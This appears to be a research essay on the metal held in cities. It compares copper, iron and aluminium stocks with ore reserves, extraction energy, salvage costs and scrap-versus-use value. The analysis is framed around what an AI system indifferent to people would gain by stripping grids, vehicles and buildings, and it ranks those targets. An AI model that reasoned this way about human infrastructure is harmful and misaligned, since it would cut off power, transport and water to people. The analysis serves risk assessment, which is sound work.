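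The copper industry estimates that 470 million tonnes of copper are in use, in power cables, building wiring and pipes, vehicles and appliances. China has the most. The United States and Canada have 85.8 million tonnes, and Europe has 83.4 million. Zibell and colleagues used a different model and estimated 70 million tonnes for the EU in 2016. Part of the difference between the two European figures is that the higher one is for 2020 and includes Britain. In the United States, 42% of copper products go into buildings. Buildings probably hold more than 42% of the copper in use there, since wiring and pipes tend to outlast cars and electronics.

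### Compared with ore, and with the whole crust

The US Geological Survey publishes yearly estimates of how much metal remains in the ground. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists 980 million tonnes in reserves, 1.5 billion tonnes in identified resources, and an estimated 3.5 billion tonnes in undiscovered deposits. *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026) lists 87 billion tonnes of iron in reserves and more than 260 billion in resources. Aluminium comes from bauxite, and *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026) lists 29 billion tonnes of bauxite in reserves and 55 to 75 billion in resources. It generally takes 4 tonnes of bauxite to make a tonne of aluminium. *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026) gives the output of new aluminium in 2025 as 74 million tonnes.

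Round textbook figures for area, thickness and density give a good enough estimate of the mass of the Earth's crust. Continental crust covers about 210 million square kilometres and is about 35 kilometres thick on average. At 2.8 tonnes per cubic metre, it weighs 2.1 × 10¹⁹ tonnes. Oceanic crust covers about 300 million square kilometres but is only about 7 kilometres thick, and at 2.9 tonnes per cubic metre it adds 0.6 × 10¹⁹ tonnes. The total is 2.7 × 10¹⁹ tonnes. A built mass of 1,100 billion tonnes is one part in 25 million of that, and 1,400 billion is one part in 19 million.

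By mass, the Earth's crust is roughly 5% iron and 8% aluminium. Copper makes up about 50 parts per million, though published values vary by about a factor of two. The table compares the metal in use with the metal in the ground.

| Metal | In use (billion tonnes) | New metal in 2025 (billion tonnes) | Reserves (billion tonnes) | Resources (billion tonnes) | Amount in the crust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
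| Iron, mostly as steel | about 40 | 1.6 | 87 | over 260 | 30 million times the amount in use |
| Aluminium | 1.2 | 0.074 | about 7 | 14–19 | 2 billion times |
| Copper | 0.47 | 0.023 | 0.98 | 5.0, including undiscovered | 3 million times |

The built environment holds about 25 years' worth of iron production at the current rate, 20 years' worth of copper and 16 years' worth of aluminium. It holds nearly half as much iron and copper as reserves do, so cities would be a large enough source of both to matter to an AI system that had to rely on today's mining methods. Cities would matter less for aluminium, because reserves are about six times the amount in use. Merrill notes that most major producing countries also have practically inexhaustible amounts of aluminium in clays and other materials that are not currently worth processing.

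All of this is tiny compared with the Earth's crust. If a system could extract copper from ordinary rock, dismantling every city on Earth would increase its potential supply by about one part in 3 million. Soares's reply that an indifferent system can take both still applies, even though the cities would add so little. Advanced technology makes a city easier to dismantle, but it also makes the city's metal less important by opening up far larger sources. How soon ordinary rock becomes usable depends on the cost of extraction, which these quantities don't measure.

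### How much copper is still in use?

Copper estimates conflict in a way that could change the comparison with reserves. In the slides *Copper circularity*, Tissot of the International Copper Association's European branch gives 470 million tonnes and describes this as two-thirds of all copper produced since 1990. That can't be right, because two-thirds of production since 1990 would be less than 430 million tonnes even if mines had produced as much every year as they did in 2020, and output was much lower in the 1990s. On its web page, the Association says two-thirds of the copper produced in the last 100 years, which fits much better, so "1990" is probably a slip for 1900. Flanagan puts past production up to 2015 at 600 million tonnes. Another five years of mining brings the total to about 700 million, two-thirds of which is 467 million.

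Some projections of economic growth skip the lifetime step and treat nearly all the copper ever mined as still in use. That would give about 700 million tonnes for 2020, about 50% more than the industry's estimate. The industry's figure is the better one for copper in use, because much of the copper mined has been thrown away. Tissot estimates that 150 million tonnes are in landfills. The remaining 80 million tonnes or so of the difference includes metal lost in processing, worn away in use or left behind in disconnected cables. An AI system could still have a use for some of this copper, and taking it from a landfill would not disable any working cables. But counting it as part of the built environment overstates how much copper dismantling infrastructure would yield.

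The figure of 470 million is not exact either. The International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017) used an earlier version of the industry's model and estimated that 441 million tonnes were in use in 2015, when the stock was growing by about 14 million tonnes a year. Growth had slowed to 9.5 million tonnes a year by 2020. At rates between those two, the stock would have reached about 490 to 510 million tonnes in 2020.

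A larger uncertainty is what happens to copper at the end of its life. In the model, 13.67 million tonnes left use in 2020, but the industry could trace only 5.91 million tonnes to scrap collected from discarded products. Another 0.52 million tonnes dissipated or stayed where it was, unused. The remaining 7.24 million tonnes is more than half of the outflow, and the Association says this part of the chain needs more research. Some of it probably went to landfill or was recycled along with other metals. Products may also last longer than the model assumes, in which case some of this copper never left use. If half of the 7.24 million tonnes had stayed in use, the stock would have grown by 13 million tonnes in 2020 instead of 9.5 million.

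If the model is roughly right, about 3% of the copper in use comes out of service every year, equal to two-thirds of annual mine production. An AI system could buy that copper, or collect the part that nobody recycles, without dismantling anything people still use. It would need to take working equipment only if it wanted more copper than this and could not get the rest from mines.

### How far the estimates disagree

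*Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* (Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 studies of cities, countries and the world. About 80% of the global estimates for a given use, such as buildings or roads, were within a factor of 2.4 of each other. The corresponding factor was 3.1 for the United States and 6.5 for China. The paper reports these as differences of 140%, 210% and 550%, calculated by dividing the highest estimate by the lowest and subtracting one.

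Global estimates of the material in roads differ by a factor of 1.6, and those for non-residential buildings by a factor of 7. Estimates of a single material in one kind of structure vary even more. For copper in non-residential buildings, they differ by a factor of 100 globally and 260 for China.

The disagreement comes largely from the inputs. Estimates of floor area in the United States differ by a factor of three depending on whether they use official statistics or aerial and satellite data. Builders also don't always follow the plans, and one study of bridge foundations found 38% more concrete than the drawings showed. Streeck and colleagues point out that even close agreement would not prove the estimates accurate. They checked fifteen global studies for uncertainty ranges, and only seven reported any for their own results.

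Estimates of national totals for a single material agree better. Across studies, the typical spread (the standard deviation divided by the average) ranged from 20% for cement to 40% for aluminium. Mining and production records limit how large a total can be, but they help little in dividing it among hospitals, offices and substations. The comparison of cities with ore reserves needs only the totals, so it is fairly secure. A plan to dismantle particular buildings for copper would depend on estimates for those buildings, which are much less reliable. Even for Vienna, one of the best-studied cities in the world, estimates of the copper in buildings differ by a factor of 25, so anyone who wanted that copper would probably have to survey the buildings first.

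## Is metal cheaper to get from a city or from ore?

Copper makes up a much smaller share of everything people have built than of the ore that companies mine. The copper in use in 2015 was about 0.04% of the built mass. Copper ore averages 0.58% copper, according to Philibert and Arndt (2025), in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*. But an AI system could take just the cables from a city, and their conductors are almost pure metal. Whether this is cheaper than mining depends on how much work it takes to find, break out, sort, transport and refine the metal.

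### Why poorer ore takes more energy

To get copper from a typical sulphide ore, a company blasts the rock, crushes it and grinds it to powder. It then mixes the powder with water and blows bubbles through it. Grains of copper mineral stick to the bubbles and float off, leaving the waste behind. This step, flotation, yields a concentrate that is 20 to 30% copper. A smelter then removes the sulphur, and finally an electric current refines the copper.

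Halving the ore grade doubles the rock that has to be mined and ground for each tonne of copper, so if nothing else changes, the cost of these steps is inversely proportional to the grade. Smelting doesn't follow this rule, because the concentrate has much the same composition whether it came from rich or poor ore.

The figures below show this in megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of copper (one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ). Marsden derived them in 2008 from eight Freeport-McMoRan mines, and *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) reproduces them.

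| Stage | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing and grinding | 7–12 | 14–23 | 28–46 |
| Flotation, regrinding and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting and refining | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Total | 33–37 | 49–58 | 80–99 |

Halving the ore grade from 1% to 0.5% doubles the mining energy but raises total energy by only about half. Halving the grade again raises the total by about two-thirds, because smelting is now a smaller share of it.

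Researchers often summarise the relationship as E = k/Gⁿ, where E is energy per tonne of metal, G is the grade and k is a constant. With n = 1, halving the grade doubles the energy. Fizaine and Court (2015), in *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion*, estimated n at 0.60 across 34 metals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.78. For copper alone, using another group's data, n is 0.86. Each halving of the grade raises the energy by 52% if n is 0.60 and by 81% if n is 0.86. The 0.60 estimate is a poor guide to any single metal because it comes from comparing metals, such as gold and iron, that differ in chemistry as well as grade.

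Koppelaar and Koppelaar found that energy use rises much more steeply as grade falls. They collected 191 yearly figures from 28 copper operations, covering only the steps up to concentrate. Their best fit for surface mines with flotation is ln E = 1.46 + 0.00037D + 0.0119/G, where E is energy in MJ per kilogram, D is the depth in metres and G is the grade as a fraction. At a depth of 300 metres, this gives 52 MJ at a grade of 0.5%, 95 MJ at 0.4% and 255 MJ at 0.3%. Under the simple inverse rule, energy use would rise from 52 MJ at 0.5% to only 87 MJ at 0.3%.

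Some of this makes physical sense. Poorer ores often have smaller mineral grains, so the mill has to grind them more finely. But the fit extends well beyond the data, in which no surface mine of this type used more than 97 MJ per kilogram of copper. Philibert and Arndt mention a Swedish mine, Aitik, whose ore is 0.25% copper. The formula gives at least 560 MJ per kilogram there. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy alone would cost most of the roughly $9 that a kilogram of copper sells for. The inverse rule is a safer guide for ore of this kind. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found no significant effect of grade in mines that dissolve the copper out of heaps of rock with acid, which avoids the grinding.

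Technology has also offset most of the decline in grades so far. In 1930, when the average grade was 1.7%, producing a kilogram of copper took about 70 megajoules (MJ). By 2010 the grade had fallen to 0.7%, but the energy required was 69 MJ. With an exponent of 0.86 and no technical progress, it would have been about 150 MJ. Energy use stayed nearly flat even though miners had to move more waste rock. Rötzer and Schmidt (2020), in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, estimate that open pits removed 1.1 tonnes of waste rock per tonne of ore in 1930 and 2.5 tonnes in 2010.

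### The mineralogical barrier

Flotation works only if the copper is in grains of its own mineral, which it isn't in ordinary rock. In *Earth resources*, the geologist Brian Skinner (1979) explains why, using lead as an example. Lead makes up about 0.001% of the continental crust. Even rocks with twenty times that much usually contain no lead mineral, because lead atoms are close enough in size to potassium atoms to take their places in common minerals such as mica. A metal forms its own mineral only when there is more of it than the common minerals can absorb, which for most scarce metals happens at roughly 0.1%.

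Below that grade there are no copper grains to float off, so extracting the copper means breaking down the host mineral chemically. Skinner called this jump in cost the mineralogical barrier. Iron and aluminium don't have one because they are abundant enough to form their own minerals in many common rocks. Lower-grade iron ore still contains iron minerals, and clay can replace bauxite as a source of aluminium.

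Skinner used work on extracting aluminium from clay to estimate the size of the jump. He assumed that copper sits in a dark mica called biotite, that biotite makes up a third of the rock, and that treating a tonne of biotite takes as much energy as treating a tonne of clay. In modern units, copper would take about 580 MJ per kilogram to extract from 0.1% sulphide ore, and about 5,700 MJ from rock with 0.1% copper held in biotite. Extending his calculation to average crust, which is 0.005% copper, gives about 113,000 MJ per kilogram, some 1,600 times the energy used in 2010.

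Skinner admitted that this is a long extrapolation from a different metal, although he thought it optimistic if anything. It's also uncertain how sharp the barrier is. *Modelling the Skinner Thesis* (Auping, 2014) reports that Gerst examined grades and production in 2008 and could not tell whether copper has two separate peaks of abundance, one in ores and one in common rock, or a single smooth distribution. Skinner also identified a possible intermediate source in the metal-rich nodules on the deep-sea floor, some of which contain as much as 1.5% copper.

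He also estimated that ore minerals hold between 0.001% and 0.01% of a given scarce metal in the crust. For copper in the continents, that would be roughly 10 to 100 billion tonnes, much of it too deep to reach. The copper in use is at most about 5% of this. A system with very advanced mining would therefore probably find most of its copper in ore, even if it never crossed the barrier. A system that had used up the ore it could reach would find copper far easier to extract from cities than from granite.

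### The cable and the trench

The built environment as a whole is 0.04% copper, which is below the grade at which the barrier appears. But the barrier doesn't apply to buildings, because it comes from copper atoms sitting inside other minerals, and the copper in a building is already metal.

Mining and milling a tonne of 0.5% ore takes about 180 MJ on Marsden's figures and yields up to 5 kilograms of copper. If a system treated a city the same way, crushing concrete, gravel and cables together, it would get 400 grams of copper per tonne and use about 450 MJ per kilogram, more than eight times the total for ore. Stripped cable needs no mining or milling. The relevant grade is therefore that of all the material the system has to move to reach the copper.

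For a buried cable, the ore grade has to count the soil in the trench. *Urban mining* (Krook, Carlsson and colleagues, 2011) covers the power grids of two Swedish cities, Gothenburg and Linköping, where a large cable contains 3.3 kilograms of copper per metre. If the trench is half a metre wide and 70 centimetres deep, each metre holds about 630 kilograms of soil, and the grade is 0.5%, much the same as in a copper mine. A small cable that connects a house contains 0.83 kilograms of copper per metre, which gives a grade of 0.13% in the same trench.

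The copper in Linköping's grid cables is easy to find because the company that runs the grid has a digital map showing each cable's position, type and length, and whether it is still in use. Mining companies have to search for new deposits, and USGS's *Economic filters evaluating porphyry copper deposit resource assessments* warns that more of these are likely to be in remote places and deep under other rock.

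But digging up the cable costs far more than mining. Krook and colleagues estimated that recovering disused cable in a city costs €112 per metre, which covers digging, storing the soil, renting the land, closing the street to traffic and laying new asphalt. At the copper price of June 2010, the large cable was worth €16 per metre and the small one €4. For digging to pay for itself, the price would have had to rise sevenfold for the large cable and at least twenty-five-fold for the small one. Prices have since risen by much less than that.

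At the 2010 price, a tonne of 0.5% ore contained about €27 worth of copper, so a mine had to dig, grind, smelt and refine it for less than that. By comparison, opening and repairing the trench costs nearly €180 per tonne of soil, on the assumed dimensions.

If the street is already open for other work, the extra cost of removing an old cable falls to between €5 and €21 per metre, and recovering the large cable is often profitable. But repairs are infrequent. Linköping University's *Welcome to the world of the urks* estimates that recovering cables this way would take 100 years in Linköping and would reach only the 60% that lie close to the working grid.

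The quantities are also small. Krook and colleagues found a little over 150 tonnes of disused copper in Linköping's grid and about 1,700 tonnes in Gothenburg's. S&P Global describes a new Swedish mine, Viscaria, that is to produce 26,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, it would produce as much copper as Linköping's disused cables contain in two days, and as much as Gothenburg's in about three weeks. Even Gothenburg's whole working grid, which supplies 251,000 customers, holds only 9,500 tonnes, or about four months of the mine's output. But Viscaria costs about $900 million and takes years to build, while the cables are already in place.

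Some owners of old cable do remove it from the ground. BT, the British telecoms company, intends to recover 200,000 tonnes of copper from its telephone network, according to Analysys Mason's *Recovering copper leads to potentially huge volumes of avoided emissions*. That is about seven years of the Viscaria mine's output.

### Steel in concrete

Reinforced concrete typically contains around 100 kilograms of steel bars per cubic metre, or about 4% steel by mass. Iron ore is usually 30 to 65% iron. A demolition crew therefore has to break up about 25 tonnes of concrete to get a tonne of steel, while miners need to dig only 1.5 to 3.3 tonnes of ore for a tonne of iron.

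But the bars are already metal, so remelting them avoids the energy needed to separate iron from oxygen in ore, which is at least 7.4 GJ per tonne of iron, however good the technology is. Marsden's figures imply that the first crushing takes only about 9 MJ per tonne of rock, or 0.2 GJ for 25 tonnes. Breaking up a building takes more, since the machines have to pull down walls before they can crush them. But even ten times as much energy would be about 2 GJ, far less than remelting saves.

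The low price of iron is an obstacle to demolishing buildings for their steel. Philibert and Arndt put it at about $200 to $400 per tonne, so the bars in a tonne of concrete are worth between $8 and $16. Demolition would have to cost less than that per tonne of concrete to pay for itself in steel. Contractors do sell the bars from buildings they demolish, but the reason for the demolition is usually that someone wants the site.

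An AI system might not choose its source of metal by price. If it had plenty of machines but little electricity, concrete would be a more attractive source to it than to a human scrap dealer. An iron mine would be better if it had few machines and plenty of electricity, because each machine-hour there yields more metal.

### What scrap saves in the furnace

Fizaine and Court use Rankin's 2011 figures for the energy needed to make steel, aluminium and copper from ore. The table's scrap figures are round textbook values, and its last column shows the heat needed just to melt the metal.

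| Metal | From ore (GJ per tonne) | From scrap (GJ per tonne) | To melt it (GJ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 23 | about 7 | 1.3 |
| Aluminium | 212 | 10–25 | 1.1 |
| Copper | 33–64 | 10–15 | 0.7 |

For copper from ore, the lower figure is for smelting and the higher one is for leaching. Neither is quite comparable with the 69 GJ for 2010, which also counts energy used further up the supply chain. Carbon emissions give a rough check on the saving for copper. Analysys Mason cites figures that work out at about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of mined copper and 0.6 to 1.5 tonnes per tonne of recovered copper, so recovery emits 15% to 39% as much.

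Recycling aluminium saves the most energy because aluminium binds so strongly to oxygen. Splitting its oxide takes at least 31 GJ per tonne of metal, and smelters use about 50 GJ of electricity. Burning the sulphur out of copper ore, by contrast, gives off heat, and much of the energy used to produce copper from ore goes into moving and grinding rock. Better mining machines could therefore greatly reduce the advantage of copper scrap, but they could not remove the advantage of scrap steel or aluminium, because the oxygen in those ores would still have to be removed.

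Scrap copper is also cheaper to transport. Stripped cable is almost entirely copper, whereas concentrate is 70 to 80% other material, and much of it crosses an ocean to reach a smelter.

### Sorting

These savings assume clean scrap, which is harder to get from products that contain many materials. Information theory offers a simple measure of how mixed an object is: H = −Σ cᵢ log₂ cᵢ, where cᵢ is the share of each material. H is roughly the number of yes-or-no sorting steps an average piece needs. Pure copper scores 0, a cable that is 80% copper and 20% plastic scores 0.7, and a gadget made of sixteen materials in equal amounts scores 4. Recyclers can profit from a high-scoring product only if its contents are valuable, so a circuit board with gold in it may be worth recycling, but a plastic toy with a motor is not.

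The measure doesn't account for how the materials are joined. Two metals that a worker can unscrew are much easier to separate than two that are glued or melted together. Reuter and van Schaik argue in *Opportunities and limits of recycling* that recyclability depends on how materials come apart when a product breaks, and that common design methods neglect this. The International Copper Association notes that some copper is lost in recycled steel or aluminium. When a car is shredded, for example, bits of wiring can go into the furnace with the steel, and steelmakers have no cheap way to remove the copper afterwards.

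The most optimistic cost study is Zeng, Mathews and Li's *Urban mining of e-waste is becoming more cost-effective than virgin mining*, which examined old television sets using cost data from eight recycling companies in China. According to ChemistryViews, they found that pure copper and gold from this waste cost about as much as the same metals from ore. They also calculated that getting the metals from ore costs 13 times more, the figure that made headlines.

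The factor of 13 is a poor guide to what an AI system would pay. Zeng and colleagues reached it by deducting the recyclers' income from selling other materials, which is fair, but also government subsidies, which only move the cost to taxpayers. The recyclers also worked with televisions that people had thrown away.

The study's cost for mined copper may be too low. Recycling International's *Forget about metal ores, ‘urban mining’ is 13 times cheaper* gives it as $0.80 to $1.60 per kilogram. If Viscaria runs for 20 years, its construction alone will cost about $1.60 per kilogram. The finding that costs are roughly equal is easier to believe than the factor of 13, and it applies to a product that is rich in copper and has already been delivered to the recycler.

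### How much copper people actually recover

The copper industry's figures for 2020 imply that people recover less than half of the copper in discarded products. The rate varies by product. The Recycled Materials Association's *Available Recycled Aluminum and Copper in the United States* (2025) compiles estimates of about 75 to 80% for vehicles, 60 to 70% for construction, and 30 to 40% for electrical and electronic goods. The rate for construction depends heavily on whether anyone digs up the buried cable.

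These rates fit the idea that ease of separation matters more than the amount of metal. A car is large and can be towed to a scrapyard, while a phone charger holds a few grams of copper and is left in a drawer. Buildings hold much more copper than consumer products do, but they last so long that discarded products contain more copper each year than building scrap.

The same publication estimates that Americans have abandoned, stockpiled or left in place 34 million tonnes of copper, 35 times the amount of recycled copper the country uses in a year. It calls this copper "available" and uses the estimate to argue against restrictions on scrap exports. Much of it is electrical copper, including old underground cable of the kind that Krook and colleagues found too expensive to dig up, so "available" overstates how easy it is to recover. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, a system that wanted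 copper from American cities could get tens of millions of tonnes without cutting off anyone's power, provided it could make the digging cheaper.

### If robots did the work

Cheap robot labour would lower the cost of both mining ore and salvaging metal from cities. It would probably lower salvage costs more, because mines have already replaced most of their workers with huge trucks and mills, while stripping a house is still slow manual work. Suppose a house contains 100 kilograms of copper wiring and a robot takes 40 hours to pull it out. The robot recovers 2.5 kilograms an hour, worth about $22 at $9 per kilogram, which is less than many human workers cost. A mass-produced robot that runs day and night might cost a few dollars an hour, and at that rate even an empty house with half as much copper would be worth stripping.

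If digging the trench takes as much energy per tonne as mining does, extracting copper from the large Swedish cable takes about 13 MJ per kilogram and recycling it takes at most another 15 MJ, compared with around 53 MJ for copper from 0.5% ore. Most of the €112 per metre therefore pays for labour, equipment and the care needed to work in an inhabited city. A system indifferent to people would not lay new asphalt, rent the land or direct traffic, but it would still need digging machines that it could otherwise use elsewhere.

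Automation could also make mining cheaper, which would make salvage less worthwhile. If it lowered the cost of mined copper by 40%, the copper in the large cable would be worth €9.60 per metre instead of €16, and digging would have to become 91% cheaper to break even, instead of 86%. A robot that can find and free the wiring in any building would also need much more skill than a driverless mining truck. Mines repeat the same few operations on millions of tonnes of similar rock, while buildings differ from one another and from their plans.

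If ore ran short, the balance would change more sharply. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 5,700 MJ that Skinner gives for a kilogram of copper from 0.1% biotite rock would cost about $79. Digging up the large Swedish cable costs about €34 per kilogram of copper, including labour and street repairs. A rational miner would dig up cable of this size long before mining ordinary rock, but it would probably use more aluminium before doing either. An aluminium conductor has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs less, and aluminium has no mineralogical barrier.

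### Which things would go first

The ranking below covers only the cost of getting the metal, not each object's value in use. The order is a judgment based on purity, access and the amount of metal in one place, and neighbouring rows could easily swap.

| Target | What makes it attractive | What makes it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead lines, transformers and substation equipment | Nearly pure copper and aluminium, above ground and easy to locate | Cutting the power safely, draining oil |
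| Vehicles and large machines | Mostly metal, and easy to move whole | Separating copper from steel |
| Electronics | Copper and gold | Collecting small items, many materials mixed together |
| Rails, bridges and steel frames | Large pieces of steel | Cutting and lifting, for a cheap metal |
| Wiring and pipes in buildings | Nearly pure copper | Slow work in buildings that are all different |
| Buried cables | Nearly pure copper and good maps | Digging |
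| Reinforced concrete | Steel that is already metal | 25 tonnes of concrete per tonne of steel |
| Plain concrete, gravel and asphalt | Almost nothing | Enormous mass |

Vehicles should rank high partly because they can move under their own power. A system that controlled a fleet of driverless cars could send them to the steelworks.

A system that took every object in the upper half of the table would leave cities without transport or electricity. But movable products make up only about 1% of the built mass, and power lines and steel structures add a few per cent at most, so most of each city would still be standing.

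## Is infrastructure worth more working or as scrap?

Transformers and overhead lines are some of the cheapest places in a city to get metal, but the city depends heavily on them. Anyone who gains control of one has to choose between scrapping it and keeping it running. For example, suppose the metal in an old van is worth $500 and stripping it out costs $100. Scrapping the van makes sense only if it would earn less than $400 over the rest of its life.

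Dismantling an asset for its materials is generally worthwhile only if S − C > V, where S is what the recovered materials are worth to the taker, C is the cost of taking the asset apart, and V is what the asset is worth to the taker in working order.

All of these depend on who the taker is. A bridge may save drivers millions of dollars a year, but V is zero for a taker who never crosses it and doesn't care about drivers. V can't exceed the cost of replacing the asset plus whatever the taker would lose while waiting for the replacement. S can't exceed what it would cost the taker to get the same metal elsewhere, such as from a mine. The rule leaves out the value of the site, which is a reason for displacement rather than dismantling.

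### The metal in a country

On 1 December 2026, copper sold for $12,251.50 per tonne in London and aluminium for $2,838.50, according to 每日经济新闻's *伦敦基本金属多数上涨，LME期锡涨1.84%* (2026). At that copper price, the 85.8 million tonnes of copper in use in the United States and Canada are worth about $1.05 trillion. If Americans have as much steel per person as people in the EU, the United States holds about 4.8 billion tonnes, worth $1.4 trillion at $300 per tonne. Aluminium adds about $0.3 trillion if Americans have twice the world average per person. Together, the three metals are worth roughly $2.8 trillion.

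In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving values the fixed assets of the US economy at roughly $50 trillion. The metal is therefore worth about 5.5% as much as the working assets. The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, but the differences mostly make scrap look more valuable than it is. The copper figure includes Canada, the metal includes family cars and appliances that fixed assets normally leave out, and Binder's model uses data from 2017, when buildings and machines were cheaper.

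A world estimate gives much the same result. The steel, aluminium and copper in use are worth about $17 to $25 trillion, depending mainly on the price of steel. Conversable Economist's *World wealth human physical and natural* (2022) gives the World Bank's figure for the world's total wealth in 2018 as $1,152 trillion, but that is too broad for this comparison because it includes people's skills, forests and oil. If about three-tenths of that total is produced capital, and a fifth of the produced capital is urban land, then buildings and equipment are worth around $280 trillion, and the metal is worth 6 to 9% of that.

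These sums use the price of refined metal, and scrap sells for less. The discount is small for clean copper and larger for mixed scrap. In December 2025, bright copper wire in Guangdong sold for about 81,100 yuan per tonne, and SMM's *The Alumbrera mine is expected to commence production in 2028* put the gap between refined copper and scrap at 5,142 yuan, or about 6% of the wire's price.

Metal prices also move quickly. Copper had been at $14,355 on 26 October, as 张 reported in *伦敦金属交易所基本金属26日普遍上涨* (2026), then lost 15% of its value in five weeks. But even if all metal prices doubled, the metal in the United States would be worth only about 11% as much as the country's fixed assets, before subtracting the cost of dismantling those assets.

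### A transformer, a power station and a bridge

Some assets are much further from the threshold than others. The table uses round engineering values for typical objects, with copper at the December price and steel at $300 per tonne.

| Asset | Metal in it | Value of the metal | Cost of a new one | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large substation transformer | 25 tonnes of copper, 120 tonnes of steel | $0.34 million | $5 million | 3 months to build, often after a wait of years |
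| Gas power station, 1,000 megawatts | 1,000 tonnes of copper, 30,000 tonnes of steel | $21 million | $2 billion | 2–4 years, plus any wait for turbines |
| Two-lane road bridge, 100 metres long | 300 tonnes of steel | $0.09 million | $5 million | 1–2 years |

If the power station runs 60% of the time and earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its fuel and running costs, it earns about $105 million a year. At that rate, it earns the value of its metal in about ten weeks.

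A transformer earns nothing by itself, but it may be the only way for power to reach users. If it carries 100 megawatts at the same margin, its owner loses $2,000 for every hour it is missing, and a week's loss is about equal to the value of its metal. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, also by Binder, gives three months as the time to build a large transformer and attributes the multi-year delivery times to a queue of earlier orders. A three-year wait would cost the owner about $53 million, ten times the price of a new transformer. But if a neighbouring transformer can take over the load, the loss may be close to zero, so two identical transformers can have very different values of V.

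The bridge probably fails the test for another reason, which is that S − C is negative. Demolition would cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the steel would sell for $90,000. If demolition costs $500,000 today, robots would have to cut that cost by more than 82% before even someone with no use for the bridge could profit from scrapping it.

### What if capital doubles every year?

These comparisons assume a slow-growing economy. An asset that yields 5 a year forever is worth 5/r, where r is the return the taker could get elsewhere. If r is 5%, the asset is worth 100. If capital elsewhere doubles every year, r is about 69% (the natural logarithm of 2, with continuous compounding), and the asset is worth about 7.

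| Doubling time of capital elsewhere | Required return | Value of an asset yielding 5 a year | Share of that value from the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 5% | 100 | 22% |
| 2 years | 35% | 14 | 82% |
| 1 year | 69% | 7 | 97% |
| 6 months | 139% | 4 | 99.9% |

Seven is close to the 5.5 that the metal in an average American asset is worth. At a doubling time of six months, the metal is worth more than the working asset. So if an automated economy could grow this fast, long-lived structures could lose most of their value in use and become candidates for scrap, provided robots had made them cheap to take apart. But if turning a building into usable metal takes six months while capital doubles every year, the delay reduces the metal's value by 29%, from 5.5 to 3.9.

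The power station is much safer from scrapping than the average. If capital elsewhere returns 69% a year, the station's earnings of $105 million a year are worth $152 million, still seven times the value of its metal. Even if dismantling the station cost nothing, capital elsewhere would have to double about every seven weeks before scrapping it paid.

Binder makes a related argument that a fast-growing economy would do better to build cheaper things that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billion-fold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life. For example, one bridge might cost 100 and last a century, while a flimsier one costs 60 and has to be rebuilt every ten years. At a return of 5%, the flimsy bridge costs more in total, about 152 in today's money against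 101. At 69%, the later rebuilds cost almost nothing in today's money, so the flimsy bridge costs about 60 in total against 100 for the durable one.

This has physical limits, because foundations have to bear a load and power lines have to carry a current, however soon the owner plans to replace them. Binder had Claude, an AI model, estimate how much cheaper each kind of capital could be made, and he warns that the estimates aren't based on measurements. Under those estimates, the change shortens the economy's doubling time from about 12 months to about 10. *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) points out that replacing infrastructure more often increases mining, energy use and waste.

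The economy would not necessarily tear down the durable bridges it already had, since their builders have already paid for them and keeping them costs only upkeep. But a fast-growing owner would probably cut upkeep. Suppose a repair today would keep an asset running after its tenth year. At a return of 5%, those later years are worth 61, but at 69% they are worth less than 0.01. An AI system with returns that high would stop repairing roads and water mains long before it had a reason to dig them up, and the people who depended on them would still lose them, though more slowly.

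Binder also tested demolition directly, using a model of the US economy in which a planner can tear down existing capital and reuse its components to expand industry as fast as possible. Even if the planner recovers everything at full value, electricity output doubles at most a few months sooner. Binder considers full recovery unrealistic, and it is a very generous assumption because it turns a car factory back into usable construction and machinery rather than scrap steel. Running existing capital around the clock helps far more, cutting the time to the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4.

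The planner in this model has to keep people's consumption at today's level, which rules out demolishing most housing, shops and hospitals while people use them. An AI system indifferent to people would not have that constraint, and the model doesn't show how much it would gain without it. But Binder's other reason for the small effect still applies. Housing and similar buildings make up most of the capital that a growing industry has too much of, and they are not much use for making factories.

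### Shortages

The calculation that gives 7 assumes the asset keeps yielding 5 a year, but in a boom it might yield much more. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects investors to start outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, so owners would restart idle factories.

Suppose the asset yields 50 a year for the two years the shortage lasts, and then 5 a year again. At a return of 69%, it is worth 56 today instead of 7, which is far above its scrap value. Shortages therefore protect any working asset that the new industry needs.

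A boom would also raise the price of metal. Whether infrastructure gains more value than the metal in it depends on what is hardest to expand. In Binder's model, the output of machinery and refined metals doubles within months because it starts small, but electricity takes years. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* names energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. This suggests that a shortage would raise the value of power stations and the grid more than the value of their metal, at least for the first few years. Offices and shops would not gain value in this way, since robots don't need them, and Binder counts doing without them among the largest savings that an economy without human workers could make.

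All of this applies only if growth becomes that fast. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

### Factories on trains

The Soviet Union faced a version of this choice after 1945, when it controlled eastern Germany and could run the factories there or take them home. It took so many that, according to Inventing Europe's *Factories on rails*, the Soviet zone lost 80% of its capacity to make motor vehicles, 66% of its optical industry and 50% of its chemical industry, all of which had survived the war. Soviet crews also took up railway track, often reducing main lines from two tracks to one.

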